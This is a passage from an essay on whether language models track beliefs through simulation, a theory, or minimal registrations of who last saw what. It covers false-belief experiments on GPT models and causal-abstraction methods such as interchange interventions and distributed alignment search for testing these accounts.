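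There is also a gap between steps 4 and 5, because showing that people don't simulate doesn't prove that they use a theory if there is a third possibility. Stich and Nichols, who first used the argument against simulation theory, call the two accounts "the only games in town" in *Second Thoughts on Simulation* and treat them as mutually exclusive. The minimal account is a third, at least for belief tracking. Nichols and Stich later softened their position, and took accurate predictions as a sign of simulation and inaccurate ones as a sign of something else. Saxe disagrees because people keep a theory only if it is usually right, so accurate predictions could also come from a theory.

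The bias towards one's own knowledge may have nothing to do with either theory. People may assume by default that others believe what they do, which is usually true, and adjust too little when it isn't. Or their own knowledge may come to mind more easily than a belief they have to reconstruct. In a language model, ease of recall could depend simply on order, since the true location often comes last in the story. It could also favour an answer that doesn't match reality. In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023), which introduced BigToM, many models did worse when the story stated the character's initial belief, which suggests that they anchored on it.

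### GPT-5 and the violin

In *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models*, from the workshop proceedings edited by Alon and colleagues, Yongsatianchot (2026) gave the violin story to OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, running GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. The names, objects and colours varied across the 1,350 trials, and the models answered in percentages.

GPT-5 gave the blue container about 100% in every condition and at every level of effort, so its $\lambda$ was zero. GPT-4o-mini gave it only 12–35% and spread the rest over the other containers, as if it had been asked where the violin might be. This is reality bias, not the curse of knowledge.

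GPT-4o did better when it knew where the violin was, which is the opposite of what the curse of knowledge predicts. It gave the blue container about 77% when it knew the location, but only 43% when it knew just that the violin had moved. In the latter condition, 70% of its answers tracked where the violin could be. Samuel's participants erred in the same direction, though by much less. When GPT-4o knew the location, it put 100% either on the blue container or on whichever container now stood in the blue one's place. The second answer implies that the character remembers a position rather than a container, so the error doesn't come from GPT-4o's knowledge of where the violin really is.

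GPT-5's lack of bias does not count against simulation theory. The theory predicts that answers will be pulled towards the truth when quarantine fails, but it allows quarantine to succeed. Perfect quarantine would produce 100% blue answers, but so would a theory applied without mistakes, or a registration that places the violin in the blue container. Evidence for quarantine would have to show that the true location could influence the answer and that something was blocking that influence. An experimenter could amplify the model's record of the true location and see whether the character's predicted search shifts towards it, though a shift might also mean that the intervention had damaged the model's record of the character's belief.

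An answer of 100% is not obviously the best one, because Vicki might well walk to the old spot out of habit. People who don't know where the violin is give the container there about a fifth of the total, while GPT-5's answer gives this possibility no chance.

The story may also have been in GPT-5's training data, as Birch and Bloom's paper is well known. Changing the names and colours doesn't rule this out, since a model trained on descriptions of many false-belief tests could recognise another one. In a second task, Yongsatianchot asked the models to predict how people would answer, and GPT-5 mentioned research findings in 46–62% of its reasoning traces. It predicted that people would give the blue container 80–85%, but Birch and Bloom's participants gave it 59–71%. GPT-5 therefore seems to have learned the literature on simpler false-belief tests, but not to have recalled this result.

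If GPT-5 had shown the curse of knowledge, that would not have revealed much about mechanism either. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) traces the human-like biases of language models partly to their training text, which reflects people's errors, and partly to the transformer's design and later training on human ratings. A model could therefore have learned to give biased answers from text by biased people, without failing to set aside any knowledge of its own.

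### When the speaker is the one who is wrong

A model's knowledge interferes much more when the person talking to it holds the false belief. Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, tested 24 models on KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions about belief, knowledge and truth. In one kind of question, the speaker states a belief and asks whether he or she holds it. An example would be "I believe that bats are blind. Do I believe that bats are blind?" The answer is yes, whether or not bats are blind.

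GPT-4o got 98.2% of these questions right when the stated belief was true, but only 64.4% when it was false. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The same models did much better when the false belief belonged to someone else. Newer models averaged 95% on third-person false beliefs and 62.6% on first-person ones.

The stored facts clearly interfere, but failed quarantine doesn't explain the gap between first and third person well. If the models simulated beliefs and let their own knowledge leak in, the leak should affect James's false belief about bats as much as the speaker's. A habit of correcting the user explains the difference better, because developers train assistants not to endorse falsehoods, and a "yes" can sound like an endorsement. Adding "I know this may be false, and I'm only asking what I said" to the question would test this. If the errors disappeared,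 they would be better evidence of how the model treats users than of how it represents beliefs.

### Expecting people to be rational

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, found in language models one of the errors that Saxe attributes to a naive theory. When compared with a large dataset of people's choices between gambles, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two Llama 3 models all expected people to choose more rationally than they did. The models' answers were closer to expected value, the average payoff of each gamble weighted by its probabilities. The models' inferences about people from their choices correlated highly with the inferences people make, because people also assume that others are rational.

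In people, this error supports theory-theory because they choose less rationally than they predict others will, so their predictions can't simply be copies of their own choices. Whether the same argument applies to a model depends on the model's own choices. If it follows expected value in its own gambles, simulation explains its predictions too.

Liu and colleagues found that models showed the same bias towards maximising expected value when they predicted people's choices and when they simulated people making them. Simulation theory predicts this agreement, but the agreement is weak evidence for the theory, because a model that plays the part of a person is still predicting people in another format. The relevant comparison is between the model's predictions of people and the choices it makes as an assistant.

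The violin study lets us compare a model's own answers with its predictions of people's answers. GPT-4o-mini's answers and predictions matched, with the violin's real location first in both, but it may have misread both questions. GPT-5's differed, since it gave the blue container 100% and expected people to give it 80–85%. It had adjusted for a difference between itself and people, but not by enough. It also gave competing explanations for that difference. In 15–21% of its traces, it wrote that participants' own knowledge would bias them, which is the right mechanism, and in 30–36% it wrote that the character would confuse the position with the container. This looks like reasoning from a theory about people, at least in the text GPT-5 wrote.

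### Which errors would separate the theories

| Pattern of errors | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Answers drift towards what the model knows | None of the three: quarantine may fail, a theory may include the default that others agree, or the current location may crowd out a registration |
| The model's knowledge has no influence | None of the three |
| The model expects people to be more rational than they are, and chooses rationally itself | Neither simulation nor theory-theory |
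| The model expects people to be more rational than they are, and chooses less rationally itself | Theory-theory, unless the model's situation differs when it predicts, as Short and Riggs argue for people |
| The model has a quirk that people lack, and expects people to have it too | Simulation |
| The model treats anyone who doesn't know something as having the wrong answer | Theory-theory, or a simulator that suppresses too much |

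An easy way to look for the last pattern in a language model is to give it Ruffman's bead task and ask for percentages. If the model's own knowledge leaks into its answer, green should get the highest percentage. A model that judged the other person's belief accurately would divide the total between red and green, and a model with the children's false rule would put nearly all of it on red. Short and Riggs' simulator, who can't say "green", would also choose red. The task could therefore show that something other than a leak was at work, but not that it was a theory.

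A quirk that researchers train into the model, as in the lottery-ticket experiment, would give stronger evidence than choices between gambles. A model could calculate expected value for itself and for a stranger, and give matching answers without using one set to produce the other.

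## What minimal accounts ask for: records of who last encountered what

Sally's marble, Noor's milk and Vicki's violin are each something a character saw and then stopped seeing. A record of what each character last saw, and where, gives the right answer in all three stories without a theory of belief or a simulation of anyone. Apperly and Butterfill, who proposed the minimal account, worked out how much such a record can do and where it must fail.

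### Why people might need two systems

Apperly and Butterfill made the proposal in 2009, in *Do humans have two systems to track beliefs and belief-like states?*, to resolve a conflict in the evidence. Children fail Maxi's task until about the age of four, yet Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon had found that 15-month-old infants looked longer when an actor reached for a slice of watermelon in its real location if she had not seen it move there. Similarly, answering questions about beliefs slows adults down and takes up working memory, but adults keep track of one another well enough to hold a conversation or play football.

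Apperly and Butterfill found a similar pattern in research on number. Fourteen-month-olds who see one, two or three objects go into a box will search it that many times, but after seeing four they tend to search once. Adults also have a limit of three or four when experimenters stop them from counting. Nothing about numbers explains this limit, so it is a sign of a particular system, which people have from infancy and keep after they learn to count. Counting is slower and has to be taught, but it has no such limit.

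They suggest that people likewise have a quick, restricted system for tracking beliefs and a slow, flexible one that develops later. The quick system must avoid what makes belief reasoning demanding. Suppose a woman wants to sweeten a pie and reaches for the salt because she sees white grains and takes them for sugar. To explain this, an observer has to combine a perception, a belief, a desire and an intention, and almost any other fact about her might matter.

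Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, compare the quick system to a sense of smell. Someone who doesn't know what a toxin is can still track toxicity by odour, avoiding most poisonous food by refusing whatever smells bad. Butterfill and Apperly ask whether some cue could likewise let someone track beliefs without knowing what a belief is.

### Four principles

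They build their answer in four steps, each of which adds to what an observer can predict.

1. Bodily movements form units directed at goals. A goal here is an outcome that the movements have the function of bringing about, so the observer needs no concept of intention.
2. An agent can act on an object only if she has encountered it. She encounters whatever is in her field, which contains the objects that are near enough, well enough lit and not hidden behind a barrier.
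3. An agent registers an object at a location if and only if she most recently encountered it there. To act on the object successfully, she must register it correctly, which means that it must still be there.
4. When an agent acts on an object, she acts as if it were where she registers it.

These principles have exceptions, and Butterfill and Apperly claim only that they work in a limited but useful range of cases. An experiment by Brian Hare and colleagues illustrates what the second and third contribute. A low-ranking chimpanzee was more willing to go for food if a dominant rival hadn't seen where it was. The second principle explains this when the rival had never seen the food. It isn't enough when he had seen the food and an experimenter then moved it without his seeing, because he had still encountered it. The third predicts that he will fail to get it, and the fourth predicts where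 he will go.

In symbols, let $F_t(a)$ be the set of objects in agent $a$'s field at time $t$, and let $L_t(o)$ be the location of object $o$. The place where $a$ registers $o$ is then

$$R_t(a,o) = L_{\tau}(o), \qquad \tau = \max\{t' \le t : o \in F_{t'}(a)\}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the last time $a$ encountered $o$. The registration is correct if $R_t(a,o) = L_t(o)$.

When Sally puts her marble away, both $L$ and her $R$ are "basket". After she leaves, Anne moves the marble, so $L$ and Anne's $R$ change to "box". Sally's $R$ stays "basket" because the marble wasn't in her field when it moved. When she comes back for it, the fourth principle implies that she will go to the basket, and the third implies that she won't find it. An observer can work this out from who was in the room at each point, without considering what Sally takes to be true.

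This differs from the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, because the same registration supports several predictions, and an observer can also infer it from an action. If Sally walks straight to a container and takes out the marble, the observer can conclude that she had correctly registered its location, even if he never saw her encounter it there. A language model that infers a place from an action, as in the backward stories of BigToM, might therefore need only registrations.

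An experiment by Dana Samson and colleagues provides evidence that people have some such intermediate state. Adults had to say how many objects they could see in a picture, and they were slower when a figure in the picture could see fewer of them. A rule that links one behaviour directly to another includes no record of what the figure sees, so it gives no reason to expect the adults to be slower.

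### What a registration leaves out

Apperly and Butterfill allow registrations to include properties other than location. Noor could register the pitcher as containing oat milk, and registrations like this cover most of the BigToM stories. They still can't represent some beliefs.

| What the character believes | Why a registration can't capture it |
|---|---|
| There is no milk in the fridge | There is no object for her to have encountered |
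| The oyster holds a pearl (Mei, the pearl diver) | The pearl never existed |
| Anne thinks the marble is in the box | A registration relates someone to an object, and can't contain another person's state of mind |
| The melon is large, yellow and overripe | Registrations can't combine properties without limit |
| The toy looks upside down from her side of the table | A registration records that she has encountered the toy, not how it looks to her |

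Registrations also don't combine with other states as freely as beliefs do. A registration sets one parameter of an action, such as where someone will reach. It can't combine with other states to produce a new belief. Beliefs can, as when Noor thinks that a customer is allergic to almonds and that the pitcher holds oat milk, and concludes that his drink is safe. Registrations still allow simple combinations. The earlier test in which Sally has to avoid a spider can't distinguish beliefs from registrations, because a registration of the spider in the basket would send her hand to the box, just as a belief would.

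Beliefs that come from being told something, as when a colleague tells Noor about the milk, are a less reliable test than they first appeared, because one could extend registration to count being told about an object as encountering it. A language model that learned from stories might well have learned this extended version, since stories often report what characters hear.

### Mistakes about identity

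Butterfill and Apperly's main test concerns false beliefs about who or what something is. They take an example from a thriller. Mitch believes that Charly is in Baltimore, and Charly is in fact Samantha. It doesn't follow that Mitch believes Samantha is in Baltimore, because he may not know that they are the same woman. But if Mitch registers Charly in Baltimore, he also registers Samantha there, because a registration is a relation to the woman herself, whatever anyone calls her. The same is true of standing to someone's left: anyone to the left of Charly is to the left of Samantha. Formally,

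$$R_t(m, c) = l \ \text{ and } \ c = s \ \text{ together imply } \ R_t(m, s) = l.$$

An observer who could track only registrations would therefore be unable to understand why Mitch, having found Charly, keeps looking for Samantha.

The opposite mistake, taking two people for one, is also a problem for minimal accounts. Suppose Lena thinks a pair of twins are one man. She sees one twin go into a café and then sees the other board a train, so she believes the man has left the café. Registrations place one twin in the café and the other on the train, so they give no reason to expect Lena to believe that the man has left.

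### The dog that was red and blue

Low and Watts (2013), in *Attributing False Beliefs About Object Identity Reveals a Signature Blind Spot*, tested this limit by recording where people looked while they watched films of a man standing behind a screen with a box on each side. In the practice trials, he always reached for a blue object instead of a red one (or the reverse, for other participants). Then a toy dog that was blue on one side and red on the other moved from the left box to the right box with its blue side towards him. Inside the right box, where only the participants could see it, the dog spun round to show both colours. It then went back to the left box with its red side towards the man.

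The man has reason to think that there are two dogs and that the blue one is still in the right box. A viewer who understands this will expect him to reach to the right, while a viewer who tracks registrations will expect him to reach to the left, because there is only one dog and he last encountered it on its way into the left box. Low and Watts recorded which side each participant looked at first in the 1.75 seconds after the windows above the boxes lit up. They then paused the film and asked which box the man would look in. The same people also saw a film in which a puppet moved a ball while a woman had her back turned.

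| Participants | First look correct, moved ball | First look correct, two-coloured dog | Spoken answer correct, moved ball | Spoken answer correct, two-coloured dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 three-year-olds | 94% | 6% | 31% | 13% |
| 16 four-year-olds | 100% | 6% | 75% | 56% |
| 20 adults | 90% | 25% | 100% | 95% |

People of all ages looked to the correct side for the ball and to the wrong side for the dog. Guessing would produce one or no correct first looks at the dog's boxes out of 16 only about once in 3,900 tries, so these looks were not guesses. (The paper gives the probability as above .05, which must be a misprint.) The adults then gave the right answer aloud. Low and Watts conclude that a quick system guided the participants' eyes and a flexible one produced their spoken answers. They also say that four-year-olds had no difficulty answering aloud, but the four-year-olds chose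 the right box only nine times out of 16, which is no better than guessing between two boxes.

### Objections to the second system

The dog really was in the left box, so a wrong first look is consistent with tracking a registration or just looking at where the toy is. The participants didn't just look at the toy's real location with the ball, but they might have done so with the dog if the man's view was too hard to work out in time. To look to the right, they had to remember which side of the dog had faced him on each trip, realise that he would count two dogs, and infer that one had stayed behind. The adults gave their spoken answers with the film paused, so a single system given more time for those answers could have produced their results. Low and Watts reply that adults have mature self-control and still looked the wrong way. That rules out a failure to suppress an answer, but not a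 shortage of time.

The philosopher Daniel Hutto (2017) sums up the dispute over the number of systems as "Maybe two" against "One, and only one—definitely", and attributes the second answer to Peter Carruthers. Defenders of a single system point out that to answer a spoken question, a child must also work out what the questioner wants and how the questioner will take the reply. This could explain why three-year-olds look to the right place and then give the wrong answer. Apperly and Butterfill object that one system can't explain why adults are sometimes so quick at belief reasoning, because the knowledge and self-control that make them better at it than infants also make them slower.

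The early successes may not even be real. In 2018 Louisa Kulke and colleagues tried to repeat four tasks that measure where people look in anticipation. Only one replicated, and its effect disappeared once they removed a confound. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that much of the evidence reflects simpler processes of attention and memory. Infants may look longer at a scene because its colours and movements are new to them, and the figure in Samson's pictures may direct attention to one side much as an arrow would.

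If these critics are right, there is less reason to think that infants or adults track registrations. This doesn't affect the definition, because Butterfill and Apperly asked what someone *could* represent in order to track beliefs, and left open what people actually represent. A machine might use registrations even if no person does.

### Two demands on a machine

To credit a language model with minimal theory of mind, we would need to find three things:

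- The model keeps a separate record for each character and object, which changes when the character encounters the object and stays the same when the character misses a change.
- The model keeps these records apart from its record of where the object really is.
- The same record affects the model's predictions about every kind of action directed at the object, so that changing the record changes all of them.

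A model with a separate rule for each kind of question would fail the last requirement. The lookback circuit described in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) is a possible mechanism for recording who last encountered what.

For full belief attribution, the state must also represent things as the character thinks of them, so that someone can believe one thing about Charly and another about Samantha even if they are the same person. It must be able to represent absences, things that never existed and beliefs about other people's beliefs, and it must combine with the character's other beliefs and desires. These requirements add detail to the four conditions for a belief variable, which barely covered how a belief describes its object.

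A model could meet the first set of demands and fail the second, and most of the experiments described so far would not reveal it. The ToMi and GridToM stories are about where things are, and most of the BigToM stories are about an object's properties. Even if a probe transferred perfectly between all of them, the model might still be representing only registrations.

The two demands also require different evidence. A model that handles mistakes about identity must have something beyond registrations. But a model that fails may have misread the story, as GPT-3.5 may have done with the transparent bag, so a failure favours registrations only if the model gives the wrong answer that a registration implies.

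### Identity tests for language models

There is little direct evidence on how language models handle such cases. *ToMBench* (2024), a collection of theory of mind tasks for language models, lists "identity false beliefs" as a separate category, but that label can cover both mistakes about which individual is which and mistakes about what kind of thing something is. Rose Scott and Baillargeon, for example, showed 18-month-olds two toy penguins, one solid and one that came apart and could hold a key. The two looked the same when the second was assembled. The infants expected a woman who saw it assembled to take it for the solid one and look under a cover for the one that came apart. Butterfill and Apperly argue that the infants needed only to credit her with reasoning about kinds of penguin: this one is solid and there is always one of each, so the other kind is under the cover. That reasoning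 doesn't require a mistake about which individual is which. A story in which someone takes a sponge for a rock can likewise be understood without attributing that mistake.

The broader collection *CogToM* (2026) includes tests of second-order false beliefs, which are false beliefs about what someone else believes. Registrations as Butterfill and Apperly define them cannot capture these beliefs either, although a model could pass some of the tests by recording which encounters each character had witnessed.

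*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) examines whether language models' representations reflect the difference between "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" and "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero." The first can be true and the second false if Lois doesn't know that Superman and Clark Kent are the same man. If the meaning of a sentence depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together, then the two names can't mean the same thing in every context. So a model can't rely on a single representation of the man, whatever his name, when it processes sentences about Lois's beliefs. But a model could distinguish the two sentences and still fail to use Lois's ignorance to predict where she will go.

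A suitable test would require that prediction about unfamiliar characters, because the models' training data contains a great deal about Superman. Suppose Lena's neighbour Tom performs as a masked singer called Rex. She sees Rex go into a theatre in his mask. Later she sees Tom, without the mask, go into a café, and she goes home. Tom then walks to the library. Lena wants Rex's autograph, and the model has to predict where she will look for him first. The test has two versions, which differ in whether she knows that Rex is Tom.

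| What the model tracks | Lena doesn't know | Lena knows |
|---|---|---|
| Her beliefs | Theatre | Café |
| Her registration of the man | Café | Café |
| The place where she last saw someone under the name "Rex" | Theatre | Theatre |
| Where the man really is | Library | Library |

The third row matters more for language models than for children watching a film. A model that stored its records by name and never connected Rex with Tom could get the first version right without understanding that Lena has made a mistake. Asking where Rex is now would help to detect this, since only a reader who knows that Rex is Tom would answer "the library". The third place also avoids an ambiguity in Low and Watts's experiment, where a registration and the real location gave the same answer.

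A rule that splits a character's records whenever the text contains "doesn't know that Rex is Tom" would pass both versions. So some stories should convey Lena's ignorance in other ways, for example by mentioning that she has never seen the singer without his mask.

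## Writing the three theories as causal models that interventions can test

The model's answers about Lena's search for Rex can distinguish beliefs from registrations, but no such story can distinguish theory-theory from simulation theory, because a good theory and a well-quarantined simulation give the same answers. The two theories differ in which of the model's internal states depend on which others, so we need to write down those dependencies to test the theories by changing activations.

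A causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each one. It can be drawn as a graph with an arrow into each variable from the variables in its equation. Intervening on a variable means setting its value by hand instead of using its equation, then recomputing everything that depends on it.

### The three graphs

Let $e$ be everything the story reports, including facts that some characters don't know, and let $w$ be the reader's view of where things are. For a character A, a function $q$ maps $e$ to $e_A = q(e)$, the part of $e$ that she saw or heard, in her own terms.

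Theory-theory adds three equations:

$$w = g(e;\theta), \qquad b = f(e_A;\phi), \qquad a = F(b,d).$$

The model computes the real situation with $g$, which uses $\theta$, its stored facts and ways of drawing conclusions. It computes A's belief $b$ with $f$, which uses $\phi$, its knowledge of how people come to believe things. That belief and A's desire $d$ then determine the action $a$ that the model predicts.

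Simulation theory changes the middle equation:

$$w = g(e;\theta), \qquad b = g(e_A;\theta), \qquad a = F(b,d).$$

The model now runs the same function twice, once on everything it knows and once on A's share of it. The role of $F$ also changes. It is now the process by which the model makes its own choices, run on A's belief and desire. Both results come from the same process in the same format, so the model needs a tag to mark whose result is whose. When asked what A thinks, the model reads out the result with her tag. $q$ performs the quarantine. If it lets everything through, $e_A$ equals $e$, and the model attributes the reader's view to A.

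The minimal account has the shortest graph:

$$r = R(A,o), \qquad a = \text{act on } o \text{ at } r.$$

Here $r$ is A's registration of the object $o$, and no variable stands for how she thinks of $o$.

Training fixes $\theta$ and $\phi$, so they are the same for every story, unlike the other variables. Including them in the graph shows which variables are computed by the same mechanism. $\theta$ has arrows into both $w$ and $b$ in simulation theory, but only into $w$ in theory-theory.

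### Where Ana thinks her dentist is

In the morning, Ana sees her dentist at his clinic, and he tells her he will be there all day. At noon she sees a masked singer go into a café. The singer is her dentist, but she doesn't know that. After she has gone home, he walks from the café to the park. Where does Ana think her dentist is?

In the theory-theory graph, $e_A$ contains the information that the dentist was at the clinic, that he said he would stay there, and that a singer went into a café. The model applies the rule that people generally believe what they see and what trustworthy people tell them, so $b$ is the clinic.

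A simulator feeds the same three facts into its own reasoning, concludes that the dentist is at the clinic, and attributes that conclusion to Ana. If quarantine fails, the answer depends on which of the simulator's other knowledge leaks into that reasoning. If all of it leaks, the simulator answers "the park". If only the singer's identity leaks, it reasons that the dentist went into the café and answers "the café".

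The minimal graph also gives "the café", since that is where Ana last encountered the man who is her dentist. (A model that filed its records by name would answer "the clinic", as in Lena's story.)

The answer "the café" could therefore come from a registration or from a simulation with a leak. A further question could distinguish them, such as whether Ana thinks the singer knows how to fill a tooth. A simulation that leaked the identity would produce a yes, while a registration holds only a place and so provides no basis for an answer.

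### Swapping a state from one story into another

An interchange intervention runs the network on a base input $x$ but sets some of its activations $Z$ to the values they take on a source input $x'$. We write the resulting answer as $N_{Z\leftarrow Z(x')}(x)$. We can do the same to a graph $G$ by setting one of its variables $V$ to its value for the source story. The resulting answer for the base story is $G_{V\leftarrow V(x')}(x)$.

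Suppose that in the source story Ana has just seen her dentist at the hospital. If $V$ is her belief $b$, the theory-theory graph predicts that the answer to the base question will change from "the clinic" to "the hospital". The experimenter picks the activations that might hold $b$, swaps them, and checks whether the network's answer changes in the same way. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps, over a set $D$ of story pairs, after which network and graph agree:

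$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,x')\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[\,N_{Z\leftarrow Z(x')}(x) = G_{V\leftarrow V(x')}(x)\,\right].$$

According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a graph describes the network exactly if this accuracy is 100%, and if it is lower, the accuracy gives the degree of approximation. When the base and source are the same story, the swap changes nothing, so the measure is just ordinary accuracy. A set of pairs should therefore include many in which the swap ought to change the answer.

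The table gives each graph's answer to "Where does Ana think her dentist is?" after various interventions.

| Intervention | Theory-theory | Simulation with working quarantine | Simulation in which everything leaks | Minimal account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clinic | Clinic | Park | Café |
| Swap in Ana's belief or registration from a story in which she has just seen him at the hospital | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |
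| Swap in the final event from a story in which he walks to the library | Clinic | Clinic | Library | Café |
| Swap in the singer's identity from a story in which the singer is a stranger | Clinic | Clinic | Clinic | Clinic |
| Disable the parts of the model that work out where people really are | Clinic | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable if registrations copy the model's own record of places |

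The hospital swap is the most natural experiment, but every graph predicts the same result. A success would therefore show that the model has a state for where Ana thinks her dentist is, or where she registers him, without favouring any theory. Changing the final event tests for a leak. Changing the singer's identity should change the answer from "the café" to "the clinic" under the minimal account, but leave it unchanged under theory-theory.

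Only the last row separates theory-theory from simulation with working quarantine. It tests whether two functions share their machinery, which requires disabling or editing part of that machinery, as in the experiment with Ben's whale. A swap between stories is not enough, because it changes the values of $e$, $b$ or $w$, but $\theta$ is in the weights and is the same for both stories. Damage that makes a model worse at locating the dentist may make it worse at everything, so the experimenter also needs questions whose answers should not change.

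An experimenter could also swap the simulator's tags on the two results. A question about Ana should then get the answer "the park", and a question about the dentist's real location should get "the clinic". But finding a tag would only weakly support simulation, because any system that stores the reader's view and Ana's belief in the same place needs a way to tell them apart. A theory-theorist could add a tag to the theory-theory graph without changing how the model computes $b$.

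### Finding a variable in the activations

The table assumes that the experimenter knows which activations hold $b$. Causal abstraction is a framework for finding out. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) compares neural networks with the weather and the economy, which also have so many interacting parts that people can understand them only through a few larger variables. A simple causal model is an abstraction of a network if intervening in the network and then translating its state into the simple model's terms gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention in the simple model.

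The translation can simplify the network by ignoring some activations, treating a group of them as one variable, and treating many values as one value. For example, thousands of different activation patterns might all count as "Ana thinks he is at the clinic".

The variable need not correspond to any particular neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" only if both are 1. The network adds the values of its two hidden neurons, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is above zero.

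On the input (0, 1), the neurons have the values −0.34 and 0.94, so the result is −0.34 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −1.2 and the output is "false". To test whether the first neuron stores the first input, an experimenter could replace its value with 0.60, the value it has on the input (1, 1). If the neuron does store the first input, the output should become "true", since both inputs now count as 1. But the result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the output is still "false".

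The first layer has rotated the inputs by 20 degrees, so each neuron contains a mixture of both, and the variable lies along a direction that combines both neurons. If the experimenter rotates the two values back, each coordinate equals one input. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating forward again changes the neurons to 0.60 and 1.28, which gives a result of 0.08 and the answer "true".

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns it:

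1. Choose a graph, one of its variables (say $b$), a layer and token position in the network, and a number of dimensions $k$.
2. Collect pairs of stories, and use the graph to work out the answer that swapping $b$ should produce for each pair.
3. Start with a random rotation $U$ of the activation vector, and treat the first $k$ rotated coordinates as the candidate for $b$.
4. Run the network on the base story, replace those coordinates with the ones from the source story, rotate back, and let the network finish.
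5. Compare its answer with the graph's, and adjust $U$ slightly to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay fixed.
6. Repeat until the error stops falling, then measure the accuracy, preferably on new pairs.

If $h(x)$ is the activation vector for the base story and $h(x')$ the one for the source story, the network continues from

$$h^{*} = U^{-1}\left(P_0\,U h(x) + P_b\,U h(x')\right).$$

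$P_b$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and $P_0$ does the reverse. With several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates. The remaining coordinates form what *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as an extra subspace, for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour under study. The original method requires the experimenter to try different values of $k$, while *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) presents a version that also learns $k$.

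### What a successful search has found

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the method on small networks that received two pairs of objects and had to answer "true" if both pairs matched or neither did. Three graphs solve this task. The first checks whether each pair matches, the second has a variable only for whether the left pair matches, and the third has a variable only for the identity of the first object. In the first layer, the best accuracies for these graphs were 100%, 99% and 52%, in that order, where guessing gives about 50%. The accuracies were measured on the same pairs used to train the rotation, so they are weak evidence about new inputs, but the search did rule out the third graph even though it gives all the right answers.

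The 99% for the left pair alone is consistent with the network checking both pairs, because checking both includes checking the left one. Two graphs can both fit when one is a less detailed version of the other. The theories of mindreading are not related in that way, so if two of them fit equally well, the test would not show which one describes the network.

Even with perfect accuracy, a subspace may hold something other than the proposed variable. In another experiment, BERT, an older language model from Google, had to decide whether one sentence makes another true, such as whether a man talking to someone in a taxi is talking to someone in a car. The search found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word ("taxi") implies the second ("car"). But a further search inside that subspace recovered the identity of a word with 97–98% accuracy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues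 concluded that the subspace held the two words and not the relation between them. The same check on the variable for whether two objects match found no information about the first object's identity.

The check matters for a supposed belief variable because a subspace that passes every swap for $b$ might contain two separate facts, that someone moved the marble and that Sally didn't see it. Zhu and colleagues' four-way probe could have succeeded on the same two facts. If a further search can separate them, the network represents both facts at that point but has not yet computed the belief. Under all three theories, the network needs those facts.

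### When two graphs agree on most swaps

Suppose an experimenter compares the theory-theory graph with the minimal graph on 100 swaps. In 90 of them, someone moves an object and a character sees the move or misses it, so both graphs predict the same answer. In the other 10, a character has made a mistake about identity and the predictions differ. The results might look like this:

| Swaps | Number | Network matches theory-theory | Network matches minimal account |
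|---|---|---|---|
| Both graphs predict the same answer | 90 | 88 | 88 |
| The graphs predict different answers | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| All | 100 | 91 | 95 |

The theory-theory graph's 91% match rate is weak evidence for theory-theory, because 88 of the 91 matches support the minimal account equally well. On the 10 informative swaps, the theory-theory graph matched 3 and the minimal account matched 7. Ten swaps are also too few to establish the minimal account, since a network that picked at random between the two predictions would match it on 7 or more of them about 17% of the time. If all 100 swaps had been informative and had split 70 to 30, the probability of random picking producing a result at least that favorable to the minimal account would be about one in 25,000.

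The graphs for theory-theory and for simulation with working quarantine agree on all swaps of $e$, $b$ and $w$, so they will have the same score however many of these swaps the experimenter runs.

A swap is a better test when few rival accounts predict the same answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* gives an example using stories about characters filling containers with drinks. The base story leads to the answer "coffee", and the story that supplies the swapped activations leads to "tea". If those activations carried the answer, the swap would produce "tea". The paper's causal model instead treats them as a pointer to a position in the story, such as the first drink mentioned. That drink is beer in the base story, so the causal model predicts "beer", which neither story gives on its own.

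Even perfect accuracy on every possible swap may not single out one graph. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was 1. They tested two candidate algorithms on this network and found 159 perfectly accurate ways to map an algorithm onto its neurons, including some for each algorithm. When they repeated the experiment on many networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping.

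When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to learn several functions at once, the number of possible explanations fell, at least up to four functions. Likewise, experimenters should require one belief state to produce the right answers about what Ana thinks, what she will do and why she did it, because fewer mappings are likely to meet all three demands. Méloux and colleagues' networks had only a few neurons per layer, and they accept that their findings may not carry over to language models. They also note that an explanation can be useful without being unique. Any mapping that works is enough for controlling a model's answers, but not for choosing between theories of mindreading.

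### A flexible enough map fits almost any graph

Distributed alignment search looks only for rotations, which are linear maps. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow any invertible map, we can align any network perfectly with any algorithm that gives the same answers. The proof assumes that:

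- one could list the possible inputs one by one, as one could list all texts;
- every layer keeps different inputs distinct;
- every layer can lead to every possible output;
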